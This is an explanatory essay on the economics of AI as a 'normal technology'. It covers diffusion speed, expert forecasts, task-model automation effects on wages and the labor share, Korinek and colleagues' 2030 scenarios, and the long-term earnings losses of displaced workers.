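# AI as a normal technology: who bears the cost of the transition, and where the economy may settle

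## What the normal-technology scenario is and what it leaves to worry about

"AI as normal technology" is the view that artificial intelligence will eventually change the economy profoundly, as electricity and the internet did, but over decades and at a pace that people and organizations set. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, named the view in their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, written for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They argue against the view that AI will become a superintelligence, a highly autonomous system far more capable than people. The essay describes current AI, predicts its foreseeable future and prescribes how to treat it. The economic questions depend on the prediction. The normal-technology scenario is the future in which that prediction comes true, where AI matters greatly but spreads over decades, and human work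 stays necessary.

### Four stages at different speeds

The prediction depends on a distinction between four stages that people often lump together as "AI progress." Invention is the development of new methods, such as large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Innovation turns a method into a product that a business or household can use. Adoption is the decision to use it. Diffusion is the spread of the technology through firms and households. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, a commentary on the essay, explains that diffusion requires changes in work processes, organizational structures, laws and norms, as well as purchases.

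Each stage needs its own measure, too. Narayanan, in slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, pairs invention with benchmarks (standard tests of what a model can do), products with experiments on how much they help users, adoption with surveys, and the final adaptation with economic statistics. A model that passes the bar exam has succeeded only at the first stage, because lawyers' work does not consist of answering exam questions. The slides report that some 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but that it was used in only 0.5 to 3.5% of work hours.

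In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) expect AI, like cars and social media, to have large effects on society that cannot be foreseen from the technology alone. Even so, AI capabilities can advance quickly while the economy changes slowly. Benefits and harms arrive when somebody deploys a system, not when a laboratory develops it, and many of the limits on a system's power lie outside the system, where it cannot remove them by improving its own design.

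Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) made that possibility central when they restated the thesis in November 2026, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, and they call advanced AI a transformative general-purpose technology, meaning one with uses across the whole economy. As in 2025, they still think human and organizational change sets the pace more than capability does. They chart opinion on two axes, how seriously people take AI's potential and how seriously they take the obstacles between capability and effect, and they argue for taking both seriously. In their view, many heads of AI companies and some of the industry's strongest critics take the potential seriously but ignore the obstacles, while defenders of existing professions and procedures take the obstacles seriously but ignore the potential.

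Their emphasis has also shifted. The 2025 essay argued that keeping control of AI required no drastic policy interventions, whereas the 2026 text calls for dramatic institutional change. These positions are compatible, because controlling a tool is a different task from adapting a society to it, but the 2026 text makes clear that the scenario would not be comfortable.

### Why gradual does not mean harmless

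Judging whether a slow change is also benign requires some distinctions that economists routinely make. The short run is the period in which something important cannot yet change, such as a worker's skills, the town a family lives in or the layout of a factory. The long run begins once all these have adjusted. Neither has a fixed length. If a 50-year-old bookkeeper needs fifteen years to earn their old wage again, the short run lasts for the rest of their career.

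An equilibrium is a state that persists because nobody gains by changing their own behavior alone, and it can be a bad one. For example, if buses run rarely because few people ride them, each commuter is better off driving, so the roads stay jammed even though most commuters might prefer full buses and clear roads. An externality is a cost or benefit of a decision that falls on people other than the one who decides. A firm that replaces its clerks with software compares the price of the software with the wages it saves, but doesn't count the unemployment benefits that taxpayers will pay.

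A gain in total income is also different from a gain for everyone. Suppose that 100 people earn $50,000 each, or $5 million together, and a new machine raises the total to $5.5 million. Ninety of them might gain $8,000 each while the other ten lose $22,000 each. The winners could repay the losers in full and still have $500,000 left over. Economists call this a potential Pareto improvement. It becomes an actual one, which leaves nobody worse off, only if someone compensates the losers, and markets do not do that on their own.

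With these terms, the argument from the scenario to its problems has five premises:

1. Change is gradual. AI spreads through the economy over decades, even if capabilities improve much faster.
2. People stay employable. Machines take over tasks, but enough work remains or appears for which employers and customers will pay a person.
3. Total income rises, because the economy produces more with what it has.
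4. The losses are uneven, and nothing compensates the losers automatically.
5. Institutions such as governments, schools and insurers may respond well, or they may not.

Premise 4 raises a worry about dislocation, meaning the losses that workers and places suffer between a technology's arrival and the end of the adjustment to it. A rise in total income does not remove these losses, although it could pay to compensate for them. A separate worry is that even if employers, workers and customers each respond sensibly to AI, the economy may settle after the adjustment into an equilibrium with harmful externalities that nobody chose and nobody can escape by acting alone. Premise 5 raises the remaining worry, that institutions may fail to adapt even without a sudden leap in AI, because they may not use the time they have.

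Narayanan and Kapoor do not deny the uneven losses. They expect the downsides of normal AI to resemble those of earlier technologies in capitalist societies, and give inequality as an example. Premise 2 is more contestable. They support it by arguing that jobs are bundles of tasks, that AI automates tasks rather than whole jobs, and that a growing part of human work will consist of specifying what AI should do and controlling it. Radiology is the favorite example. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because AI would outperform them within five years. Prospect magazine reports that the Mayo Clinic, a leading American hospital, now uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, and employs 55% more radiologists than in 2016. One profession cannot settle the question, especially a licensed one. Narayanan cautiously suggests that jobs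 may be more than bundles of tasks, because the projected growth of radiology does not seem to come from any ability in which radiologists still beat AI.

### Where the scenario stands among the forecasts

In a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace paper, *The AI Labor Debate*, Tawil (2026) sorts opinion on AI and jobs into three camps. The "alarmed" expect AI to replace a large portion of white-collar labor over roughly the next decade. They include Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, and the economist Anton Korinek, though Korinek and co-authors have also worked through a more modest scenario. Their conclusion holds only if AI can do most white-collar tasks, employers adopt it quickly, and too few new jobs appear to replace the old ones.

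The "patient" expect AI to displace and assist labor over several decades. They include Narayanan and Kapoor and the economist Daron Acemoglu. They stress the complex work that AI cannot yet complete, the errors that require people to check its output, and the time it takes to redesign organizations around it. The "excited" expect AI to create more work than it destroys because it makes the remaining human tasks more valuable, frees income that people spend elsewhere, and lets people start new businesses. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Garry Tan trust markets to bring this about. The labor economist David Autor thinks it is possible but depends on how societies use AI.

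Tawil reduces the disagreement to two questions, how soon AI will do many work tasks reliably and spread, and how strongly new jobs will appear. On the first question, the evidence from March 2026 was mixed. In GDPval, an OpenAI test built from professional tasks that took people seven hours on average, expert judges rated GPT-5.4's answers as good as or better than human ones 83% of the time. On the Remote Labor Index, which uses freelance projects that take several days, the best system matched the human standard on 4.17% of projects. Models have improved a good deal since then, so claims about what AI cannot do are the part of the case for gradual change that goes out of date soonest, while the argument about organizations does not depend on any particular test score.

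The fullest survey of expert expectations is Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they questioned 69 economists, 52 AI experts from industry and policy, 38 "superforecasters" (people with a proven record of accurate prediction) and 401 members of the public. Respondents first gave probabilities for three levels of AI capability in 2030:

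- In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can handle half of the freelance programming jobs that would take an experienced person a day.
- In the moderate one, it can handle almost all such jobs of five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere that people can.
- In the rapid one, it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks.

The scenarios describe what AI can do as cheaply and reliably as people, not how widely it is used. Economists gave the slow, moderate and rapid scenarios average probabilities of 38.6%, 47.4% and 14.0%. Superforecasters were a little more skeptical, giving 45.0% to slow and 12.6% to rapid. AI experts gave moderate and rapid a combined 62%, close to the economists' 61.4%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey.

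Respondents then forecast the economy, both overall and assuming a given scenario comes true. In the economists' median answers below, labor force participation is the share of adults who work or look for work, and the labor share is the part of national income that goes to workers as wages and benefits.

| Measure (United States) | Starting level | 2030, overall | 2050, overall | 2030, if rapid | 2050, if rapid |
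|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth of total output (GDP) | 2.4% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| Labor force participation | 62.6% | 61.0% | 58.3% | 59.1% | 55.0% |
| Labor share | 55.5% | 54.3% | 50.0% | 52.0% | 45.0% |
| Wealth held by the richest tenth of households | 71.2% | 73.2% | 75.0% | 75.0% | 80.0% |
| Median household income, after inflation | $80,610 | $83,967 | $93,175 | $87,000 | $100,000 |

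Most economists expect AI to progress substantially and the economy to stay close to its old trend. The reason they gave most often was that AI would spread slowly and unevenly, as electrification, cars and personal computers did. They also cited aging populations, trade wars and shortages of energy and chips. Their overall forecast is numerically close to the normal-technology scenario.

The table also supports premises 3 and 4, at least as expectations. Median household income rises while labor's share of the total shrinks. Karger and colleagues calculate that output in 2050 would be 25% larger under rapid progress than in the overall forecast, but median household income would be only about 7% higher. The comparison is rough because these are medians of separate questions, but the gap is wide.

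About half of the fall in participation under rapid progress, some 10 million jobs, would be due to AI and the rest to aging and other trends. But the median forecasts are very uncertain. The economists' 80% probability range for participation in 2050 under rapid progress ran from 45.5% to 61%. Karger and colleagues found that experts disagree mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less about whether it will arrive.

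The sample has weaknesses. The researchers contacted 4,866 experts, and 147 completed the survey. Only two of the 69 economists came from the group chosen for its prominence. Participants were also younger and more often European than those invited, though the researchers used weighting to correct for this. The survey closed in February 2026, before most of that year's surprises.

### The case that the condition fails

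Those surprises are the best reason to doubt premises 1 and 2. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts and found that nearly all of them underestimated progress. Superforecasters and the public missed by the most. Even Todd, who was more bullish than most, had expected AI to score only 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026; it reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey of more than a thousand AI researchers, the median respondent expected AI to solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. OpenAI published its AI's solution to one of the prize problems in September 2026. Some forecasts were accurate, but the large misses were all underestimates. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the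 median forecasts for that year were mostly close, except on a cybersecurity test, where they were 20 points too low.

The more serious argument is that AI has begun to speed up its own development. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, start from an estimate by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. METR judged in autumn 2026 that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate and guessed that some 80% of the acceleration was due to AI. From this, Lifland and colleagues calculate a 1.7-fold speedup from AI alone. That is five months ahead of AI 2027, their own scenario of a very fast takeoff. Progress had trailed the scenario until then, and Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, had put the actual pace at about 65% of the scenario's, and later at 75%. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues now expect an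 AI in 2027 that could replace all of a company's human AI researchers, and they give a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028. Such views have spread beyond specialists, and Croxton (2026), in *'I was seriously wrong'*, reported experts' warnings that superintelligent AI might arrive within a year.

The estimate behind these forecasts is uncertain. METR would not have been surprised by any figure between 1.3 and 3, and Lifland and colleagues acknowledged publishing in haste. Three months earlier, the chance of such a speedup was less than 4% in even the most aggressive version of their model. The world may have changed quickly, or the new estimate may be too high.

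If they are right, premise 2 becomes doubtful first, because an AI better than top experts at virtually every task would also be better at most of the new office tasks that a growing economy creates. Premise 1 also weakens, because a new company can start with AI and avoid the slow reorganization that an established company needs. Tawil notes the fear that competition from such firms could hasten layoffs. Adoption has already exceeded some forecasts. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, and by Todd's count the figure was $100 billion in July. Since revenue reflects what customers pay for, the forecasters underestimated diffusion as well as capability. In a New York Times article that Oman Observer reprinted as *Economists once dismissed the AI job threat, but not anymore* (2026), the economist Erik Brynjolfsson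 said of the usual delay before technology raises productivity, "I don't think it's going to be decades this time."

Kapoor and colleagues answer that capability was never the main constraint. In medicine, for example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but a better model does not shorten clinical trials, which take years because of regulation and safety risks. They want research on how to make testing faster, and they think people can widen this bottleneck, though AI will not remove it. They are doubtful about self-improving AI but are paying attention to it. They see a growing gap between tasks with easily checked answers, where AI has advanced rapidly, and open-ended ones. When they had AI agents conduct open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers.

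Many forecasters also expect a long delay between capability and deployment. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites an expert survey with median dates of 2047 for high-level machine intelligence and 2116 for the full automation of labor, which requires deployment as well as capability. But these dates were 13 and 48 years earlier, respectively, than those in the previous survey, so neither is very reliable.

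It is too early to tell from economic statistics which side is right. Todd observes that large effects on GDP and employment have not appeared, but also that most forecasters, including Todd, had not expected any by now. The bottleneck argument looks strongest where the result also depends on a regulator, a trial or a physical process, and weakest for finished digital work, such as software or translation, which a customer can buy from a new supplier without reorganizing anything.

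Assigning a higher probability to rapid progress does not by itself require rejecting the economists' forecasts. Someone who puts it at 90% instead of 14% can use the forecasts in the right-hand columns of the table, where output grows by 3.5% a year and more than half of adults still work or look for work. But the rapid scenario has AI surpassing people at *most* tasks. Lifland and colleagues expect AI to surpass people at virtually all tasks, and the survey offers little guidance on that case.

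## How automation divides gains and losses

The economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues expected household income to rise while workers' share of total income shrank. Economists usually use the task model to explain how both can happen at once. In this model, production consists of many tasks, each done by labor or capital, whichever is cheaper. Capital means the lasting things firms use in production, including machines, buildings, software and computing power.

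### The task model

Suppose an insurer needs to check claims. A clerk who costs $30 an hour and checks six claims in that time costs $5 per claim. If software costs $4 per claim, including the computers it runs on, the insurer switches. In general, a task goes to capital when

rental price of capital ÷ capital's output at the task < wage ÷ worker's output at the task.

The rental price is the yearly cost of using a piece of capital, whether a firm rents or owns it. Better software, cheaper computers and higher wages all shift tasks from people to machines.

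When a machine takes over a task, the money that used to pay workers for it goes to the machine's owners. This is the displacement effect. Acemoglu and Restrepo, who set out this version of the model in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* in 2019, conclude that automation always reduces the labor share and may reduce demand for labor even while it raises productivity.

The productivity effect works in the opposite direction. Caselli and Manning (2017) explain how in *Robot Arithmetic*. Firms automate to lower their costs, which usually lowers prices. Customers can then buy what they bought before and have money left over, and spending it creates work for other people, much of it in familiar occupations such as cooking or building.

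New tasks, such as a nurse reviewing a care plan that an AI has proposed, also affect workers. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, such tasks always raise both the demand for labor and labor's share of income, but nothing guarantees that enough of them will appear. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in Acemoglu and Restrepo's historical figures, new tasks roughly kept pace with automation from 1947 to 1987 but made up for only about half of it from 1987 to 2017. Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute the slower growth of employment in recent decades to this shortfall, faster displacement (especially in manufacturing) and slower productivity growth.

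### So-so automation

The productivity effect is larger when the machine saves more. Suppose the insurer pays its clerks $10 million a year to check claims. If software does the same work for $9.5 million, the clerks lose $10 million in wages, but the insurer saves only $0.5 million, which it could pass on as lower premiums. If the software costs $1 million, the clerks lose just as much, but the insurer saves $9 million, and other workers will earn part of that when policyholders spend it. Acemoglu and Restrepo call technologies "so-so" if they displace workers but save little, like the $9.5 million software.

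AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* (2026) argues from the history of farming that workers should hope for machines that far outperform them. Agriculture employed 80 to 90% of American workers in the 18th century and employs less than 2% now, yet real income per worker is about 25 times higher. Machines made corn so cheap that a pound of kernels costs about 10 cents at the farm. A one-pound bag of corn chips costs about $4, because people still have to drive the trucks, run the factories and stock the shelves. Spending has moved to the tasks that machines do badly. Similarly, computers are everywhere, but business investment in computers and software peaks at around 4% of GDP.

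The argument requires that people go on doing some of the necessary tasks, which is premise 2 of the gradual scenario. It also requires that tasks complement each other, so that when one becomes cheaper, people buy more of it but spend less on it in total. Korinek and colleagues assume this too. In their model, a 10% fall in a task's price raises its use by only about 5%. But they acknowledge that published estimates differ on whether total spending falls or rises. If cheaper machine work attracted more spending, better machines would reduce the labor share further.

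According to the formula in Korinek and colleagues, the labor share rises once AI cuts the cost of the tasks it takes over by more than about three quarters. This assumes that one new task appears for every two that AI automates and that the return on capital stays the same. The gains that Korinek and colleagues assume for mid-2026, based on field trials and leading firms, correspond to cost cuts of only 26 to 36%. An estimate they cite from people's conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, would mean a cut of about 80%. Current AI could therefore be on either side of the threshold, depending on which measurement is right.

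### A worked example

By definition, the average wage equals total output times the labor share, divided by the number of workers. If the number of workers stays the same, the changes in any two of the average wage, total output and the labor share determine the change in the third.

If workers receive 60% of income and automation reduces their share to 57%, their new share is 95% of the old one. Output then has to grow by 5.3% (1 ÷ 0.95 = 1.053) to keep the average wage unchanged. If output grows by 1.6%, the average wage falls by about 3.5%. The table starts from an output of 100 and adds two cases in which new tasks restore some or all of the lost share.

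| Case | Output | Labor share | Total wages | Change in average wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 100.0 | 60.0% | 60.0 | |
| Automation, no new tasks | 101.6 | 57.0% | 57.9 | −3.5% |
| New tasks restore half the loss | 101.6 | 58.5% | 59.4 | −0.9% |
| New tasks restore all of it | 101.6 | 60.0% | 61.0 | +1.6% |

New tasks can reverse the result, but restoring half of the lost share still leaves workers worse off. They break even when new tasks restore roughly two thirds of it, which brings the share to about 59.1%.

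These numbers are illustrative, not a forecast. In practice, output and the labor share move together, because a shift of three percentage points of income to capital normally comes with a lot of investment, which itself raises output. The average also doesn't show the difference between a clerk who lost a job and an electrician who got a raise.

### Why time matters

The example does not explain why output would grow by so little. One reason is that firms cannot get enough capital at first. Data centers and power plants take time to build, and while they are scarce, their owners can charge more for them. These higher returns attract investment. In the standard models, investment continues until capital is plentiful enough to earn only its usual return, and the rest of the gain goes to wages.

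Herbert Simon, who later won the Nobel prize in economics, argued in a 1965 book that automation can raise wages, and Digitopoly's *An old result on automation and wages* (2019) retells the argument with simple equations. In an invented example, a product sells for $1, of which 60 cents pays for labor and 40 cents for capital. A new method needs only 45 cents' worth of labor, at the old wage, and 50 cents' worth of capital. It costs 95 cents, so firms adopt it and compete for workers until the cost is $1 again. If the price of capital hasn't changed, the extra 5 cents goes to labor and wages rise by 11%. Workers are better off even though labor's share has fallen from 60% to 50%.

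But with the same number of workers, the economy now needs about two thirds more capital. If this raises the rental price of capital by 10%, the capital in each product costs 55 cents, only 45 cents remains for labor, and the wage gain disappears. If the rental price rises by more than that, wages fall, an exception Simon recognized.

Caselli and Manning proved a more general version, with many goods and many kinds of worker. New technology raises the average real wage if investment goods, such as machines, do not become more expensive relative to consumer goods, and most data suggest they have become cheaper. At least one kind of worker must gain even if this condition fails. If workers can move freely between occupations, all of them gain.

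Caselli and Manning say these results rest on several assumptions, including that labor is the only input in fixed supply and that competition does not weaken. If robots needed a rare mineral, its owners could take the gain, and firms with more market power could keep their savings as profit. The theorem also compares economies that have finished adjusting, so it does not show how long the adjustment takes. It concerns the average wage, so most workers could still lose.

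The most doubtful assumption is a constant interest rate, because it implies that savers will supply any amount of capital at the same return. *Uneven Growth* (Moll, Rachel and Restrepo, 2022) replaces it with a more realistic model, in which households sometimes lose or spend their fortunes, for instance when a business fails or an heir does not pass the money on. Somebody then has to save up that capital again out of wages, and people will only do so quickly if the return is high. When automation increases the need for capital, the return therefore rises permanently, and part of the gain stays with the owners of capital.

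Moll and colleagues simulated automation from 1980 to 2014, matched to an observed rise in capital's share of income from 34.5 to 43%. They assumed that automating a task cut its cost by 30%. In the simulation, output rose by 11%, and the return on wealth rose from 6.5 to 7.2%. The average wage was 3% lower in 2020 than it would have been without automation, and still 1% lower in the long run. In the textbook version, with the same automation but unlimited capital, the average wage ends up higher. The example shows that a fairly small rise in returns can cancel the workers' gain, though it doesn't measure what automation actually did to wages. According to *The Labour Market Impact*, a 2018 set of slides from the Bank of England, new technology harms workers in such a case because there is too little investment, not too much.

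The claim that the gains from automation eventually go to wages therefore applies to economies with plentiful capital, and it is unclear whether capital will ever be plentiful in the real economy. The next few years are less open to dispute, because capital is certainly scarcer in the short run than in the long run.

### Three scenarios for 2030

Korinek and colleagues have built these ideas into a model of the American economy up to 2030. The Anthropic Institute, part of an AI company with an interest in the subject, published it in September 2026. The researchers assign no probabilities to their scenarios, which they describe as ways to compare assumptions, not as predictions.

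The model divides workers into two groups. The first, 62% of workers, is in cognitive occupations, which include management, professional, sales and office jobs. AI affects only this group's tasks. The second group is everyone else, from electricians to cooks. When AI takes over cognitive tasks, employers need fewer people for them, but cognitive wages fall only gradually, so some workers lose their jobs. They then look for work in both groups and have a harder time finding it in the one they don't know. Meanwhile, demand for the second group's work grows with the economy, and its wages rise.

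Each scenario combines assumptions about what AI can do, how widely people use it and how much it replaces them. The first five rows of the table are assumptions and the rest are results. "No-AI path" means the level the economy would have reached without AI.

| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the economy's tasks that AI affects | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How often people use AI for those tasks | 20% | 40% | 60% |
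| Productivity gain where they use it | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Portion of that use in which AI replaces a worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New tasks for each automated task | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| GDP, compared with no-AI path | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Average wage, compared with no-AI path | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |
| Cognitive wage, compared with no-AI path | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other wages, compared with no-AI path | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
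| Labor share (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment (3.8% without AI) | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

Korinek and colleagues compare the modest scenario to a "normal technology." In it, AI affects a fifth of tasks and people use it a fifth of the time, so it does or assists 4% of all work. The 35% gain on that work (0.30 in the model's logarithms), multiplied by labor's 60% share of costs, raises the economy's overall productivity by about 0.7%. Firms also add 2.3% more capital, which contributes another 0.9 points of output. Together these raise output by 1.6%, or about ten months of ordinary growth spread over four years. Unemployment rises by a tenth of a point, and cognitive employment is 0.5% lower than in mid-2026.

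Even here, the owners of capital get about three quarters of the additional income. Capital starts with 40% of income and labor with 60%, but capital income is 3.1% higher than without AI, while total labor income is only 0.6% higher.

The modest scenario does not quite match the normal-technology scenario. It keeps the productivity gain per task at its mid-2026 level until 2030, whereas Kapoor and colleagues now expect capabilities to keep improving quickly while use lags behind. The model's results depend only on what AI can do multiplied by how much people use it. If AI could affect half of all tasks by 2030 but people used it for only a fifth of those, it would do or assist 10% of all work, which is much closer to the 12% of the substantial scenario than to the 4% of the modest one. Effects can therefore be sizable even if diffusion is slow. Anthropic's public summary of the work, *What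 will our economic future look like?*, reports that some of the economists who reviewed the model thought its most modest scenario understates what the data already show.

A GDP effect of 1.6% is slightly larger than the estimate in Daron Acemoglu's 2024 working paper, which was for years a standard reference for skeptics of an AI boom. Acemoglu used the same basic method of adding up cost savings, weighted by each task's share of the economy. His estimate is now mainly of historical interest because it predates the AI agents of 2025 and 2026.

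In the substantial scenario, the labor share falls by four points in four years, almost as much as it fell in the four decades after 1980. Korinek and colleagues also asked 10,980 American adults what they expect from AI, and the median results implied by their answers were close to this scenario. In the extreme scenario, capital income rises by 81% and total labor income hardly changes. Cognitive workers lose through lower pay or unemployment, depending on how quickly wages adjust. If wages are fully flexible, cognitive pay falls by 42% and 2.6% of these workers are unemployed. If wages are very rigid, cognitive pay ends up slightly higher than without AI, but 24% are unemployed.

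### How far to trust the results

The wage figures depend heavily on the supply of capital. Korinek and colleagues assume an elasticity of 3, meaning that the capital stock grows by 3% for each 1% rise in the rental price. This is half the long-run elasticity that Moll and colleagues use, but higher than what five years of saving at historical rates would produce. Korinek and colleagues chose this fairly high figure because AI mostly needs computing power, which investors worldwide finance and which takes only a year or two to build.

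Workers do worse if the supply of capital is limited. In the substantial scenario, the average wage is 5.6% higher than it would be without AI if capital is unlimited, and 2.1% higher if the elasticity of capital supply is 3, but 1.6% lower if the elasticity is 1. In the modest scenario, the paper's approximate formula implies that the average wage falls only if the elasticity is below about 0.8. That threshold rises to about 2.2 if either there are no new tasks or AI saves half as much per task.

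Korinek and colleagues also describe a bad combination within their range of assumptions. AI spreads and saves as much as in the substantial scenario, but it replaces workers as often as in the extreme one, no new tasks appear, and capital is scarce. GDP still rises by 7.2%, but total labor income falls by an amount equal to 4.3% of GDP. Keeping cognitive workers' income where it would have been would take 84% of the economy's gains. So premise 3, that total income rises, can hold even when compensating the losers would leave very little of the gains.

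The model leaves out several things that could change the results in either direction. Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026) objects that it calculates GDP from what the economy can produce, regardless of whether people can afford to buy it. Workers who lose their income spend less, which can put other people out of work. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that their model cannot produce this spiral. The omission matters a great deal in the extreme scenario but very little in the modest one, where hardly anyone loses a job. The model also leaves out the additional demand from building data centers, which would raise output and employment for a while, and advances in robotics, which could expose the occupations it treats as a refuge. Several reviewers doubted that occupations exposed to AI will shrink at all.

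The model's most important omission for judging the gradual scenario is the pay that displaced workers lose when they change jobs. In the model, a displaced accountant who finds work in the other group immediately earns the same as everyone there, despite leaving behind experience and seniority. Studies of earlier layoffs found that displaced workers often earn considerably less in their next job. All workers within a group also earn the same wage, so the model has no regions, age groups or individual careers. A rise in unemployment of a tenth of a percentage point therefore measures how many more people are out of work at one time, but not how much each of them loses.

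## What displacement costs workers and places, and how long it lasts

Unemployment is an incomplete measure of dislocation, the loss that workers and places suffer while an economy adjusts. People count as unemployed only while they have no job and are looking for one. Those who give up looking aren't counted, and neither are those who find a new job, even if it pays half as much as the old one.

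Many layoffs, perhaps most, cause little hardship and are part of how workers move from shrinking firms to growing ones. *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss* (Davis and von Wachter, 2011) puts the average American layoff rate from 1990 to 2011 at 7% of workers per quarter, or about 9 million layoffs. To find the harmful cases, labor economists study "displacement," the permanent layoff of someone who had held a job for years, usually because the employer closed or shrank. This differs from the displacement effect in the task model, since a recession or a foreign competitor can displace a worker as well as a machine can.

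Technology also changes jobs without ending them. A radiologist who starts using software to read scans has a different job but may have lost nothing. But workers can lose earnings even if they keep their jobs. In the Pennsylvania study discussed below, those who stayed at shrinking firms lost about 20% as much as those who left.

Unemployment can stay low while earnings losses grow. Suppose a new technology eliminates the jobs of 1% of a country's workers every year. Each takes six months to find another job and earns 20% less for the rest of their career. At any moment, half a percent of workers are unemployed because of the technology, so the unemployment rate might rise from 4% to 4.5%. After ten years, nearly a tenth of the workforce earns a fifth less than before, but the unemployment rate is still 4.5%.

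The Century Foundation, an American think tank, reports that three million American workers were displaced from 2015 through 2017. Unemployment still averaged 3.9% in 2018, the lowest annual rate since 1969.

### What a worker loses

Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan (1993), in *Long-term earnings losses of high-seniority displaced workers*, used employers' tax reports to follow the quarterly earnings of 5% of Pennsylvania's workers from 1974 to 1986. They selected workers who had been with the same firm for at least six years by 1980 and left it between 1980 and 1986, at a time when its employment was at least 30% below its late-1970s peak. They compared these workers with others who had equally long service and kept their jobs throughout.

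The table shows the comparison for workers who left in the last quarter of 1981, in 1987 dollars.

| Average yearly earnings | Displaced workers | Workers who kept their jobs | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974–79 | $21,868 | $24,672 | $2,804 |
| 1982 | $15,669 | $24,748 | $9,079 |
| 1986 | $19,759 | $27,767 | $8,008 |

By 1986, the displaced workers were earning $2,108 less than before, while the workers who kept their jobs were earning $3,095 more. The displaced workers would probably have had similar raises, so their estimated loss is the sum of the two figures, about $5,200.

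Jacobson and colleagues estimated that in the fifth year after the layoff, the 6,435 displaced workers in their study earned less on average than they would have without it. The gap equaled about 25% of their 1979 earnings and had narrowed little since the third year. The losses began about three years before workers lost their jobs, partly because of temporary layoffs.

If the losses continued until retirement, they would come to about $80,000 in present value (which counts later losses for less), or more than three years' pay. About $20,000 of that arose before the layoff or in the first year and a half after it. By the end of that period, virtually everyone had found stable work, so unemployment explains at most a quarter of the loss. The rest comes from lower pay in later jobs, which unemployment figures don't measure.

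Several things can make an old job hard to replace. Some skills are useful only to one employer, and a good match between worker and job may have taken years to find. Some firms pay more than the going rate, for instance because of a union. Others underpay people early on and make up for it later, so workers laid off in mid-career miss the higher pay. In the fifth year after a layoff, steelworkers and others in primary metals lost 40% of their earnings, but workers in wholesale and retail trade, where unions were weaker, still lost 29%. Workers in finance, insurance and real estate lost only 3.5%, perhaps because their skills were easier to transfer and the industry was growing.

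The losses that Jacobson and colleagues estimated for Pennsylvania in the early 1980s may not be typical. The state was an unusually bad place to lose a job at the time, and long-serving workers like those they studied made up only about 18% of displaced workers nationally. However, they left out the quarter of long-serving leavers who never again had earnings in the state's records, since some had moved away or become self-employed. Counting all of them as earning nothing would have raised the estimated losses by about 15 percentage points. *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers Revisited* found losses in Connecticut of more than 30% at first and up to 15% after six years. It attributes Pennsylvania's larger losses to the state's unusually high proportion of people receiving unemployment benefits.

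Davis and von Wachter extended the evidence to the whole country with Social Security records from 1974 to 2008. Their main group was men aged 50 or younger who had spent at least three years at a firm with 50 or more employees and left when it permanently cut at least 30% of its jobs. They added up the losses over 20 years, discounting by 5% a year:

present value = sum over years 1 to 20 of (loss in year *s*) ÷ 1.05^(*s*−1).

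A dollar lost in the twentieth year therefore counts for about 40 cents. Even with this discounting, the average loss was 1.7 years of earlier earnings for men and 1.5 for women. Men laid off when national unemployment was below 6% lost 1.4 years of earnings, and those laid off when it was above 8% lost 2.8, which is one reason the timing of AI adoption matters. Men displaced outside recessions earned 25% less than expected in the first year and still about 10% less after ten to twenty years. Men in their fifties had less time to recover, and lost 24% of what they would have earned over the following decade.

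Firms may lay off their weakest workers first, in which case some of the measured loss would have happened anyway. To check this, von Wachter and co-authors compared everyone at firms that made mass layoffs with everyone at firms that didn't, which removes the effect of whom the firm chose to lay off, and found very similar losses. The choice of comparison group matters more, since including people who quit or who lost their jobs in smaller cuts in that group reduces the estimated losses by about a quarter.

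Displacement can also harm workers' health and their children's prospects. Davis and von Wachter cite research on Pennsylvania men whose death rates rose by up to 100% soon after they lost stable jobs. The increase later shrank, but if the smaller increase lasted for life, it would shorten their lives by 1 to 1.5 years. Davis and von Wachter call this a very bad case because the local recession was so deep. But researchers have also found higher death rates after layoffs in Sweden and Norway, which have universal public health insurance and generous welfare systems. The children of laid-off parents do worse at school, and a lasting fall in a father's earnings reduces his sons' later earnings.

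Standard economic models of job search largely leave out these costs. The most realistic one that Davis and von Wachter tested produced less than a quarter of the losses that displaced workers have in the data. Korinek and colleagues' model of AI in 2030 has the same weakness.

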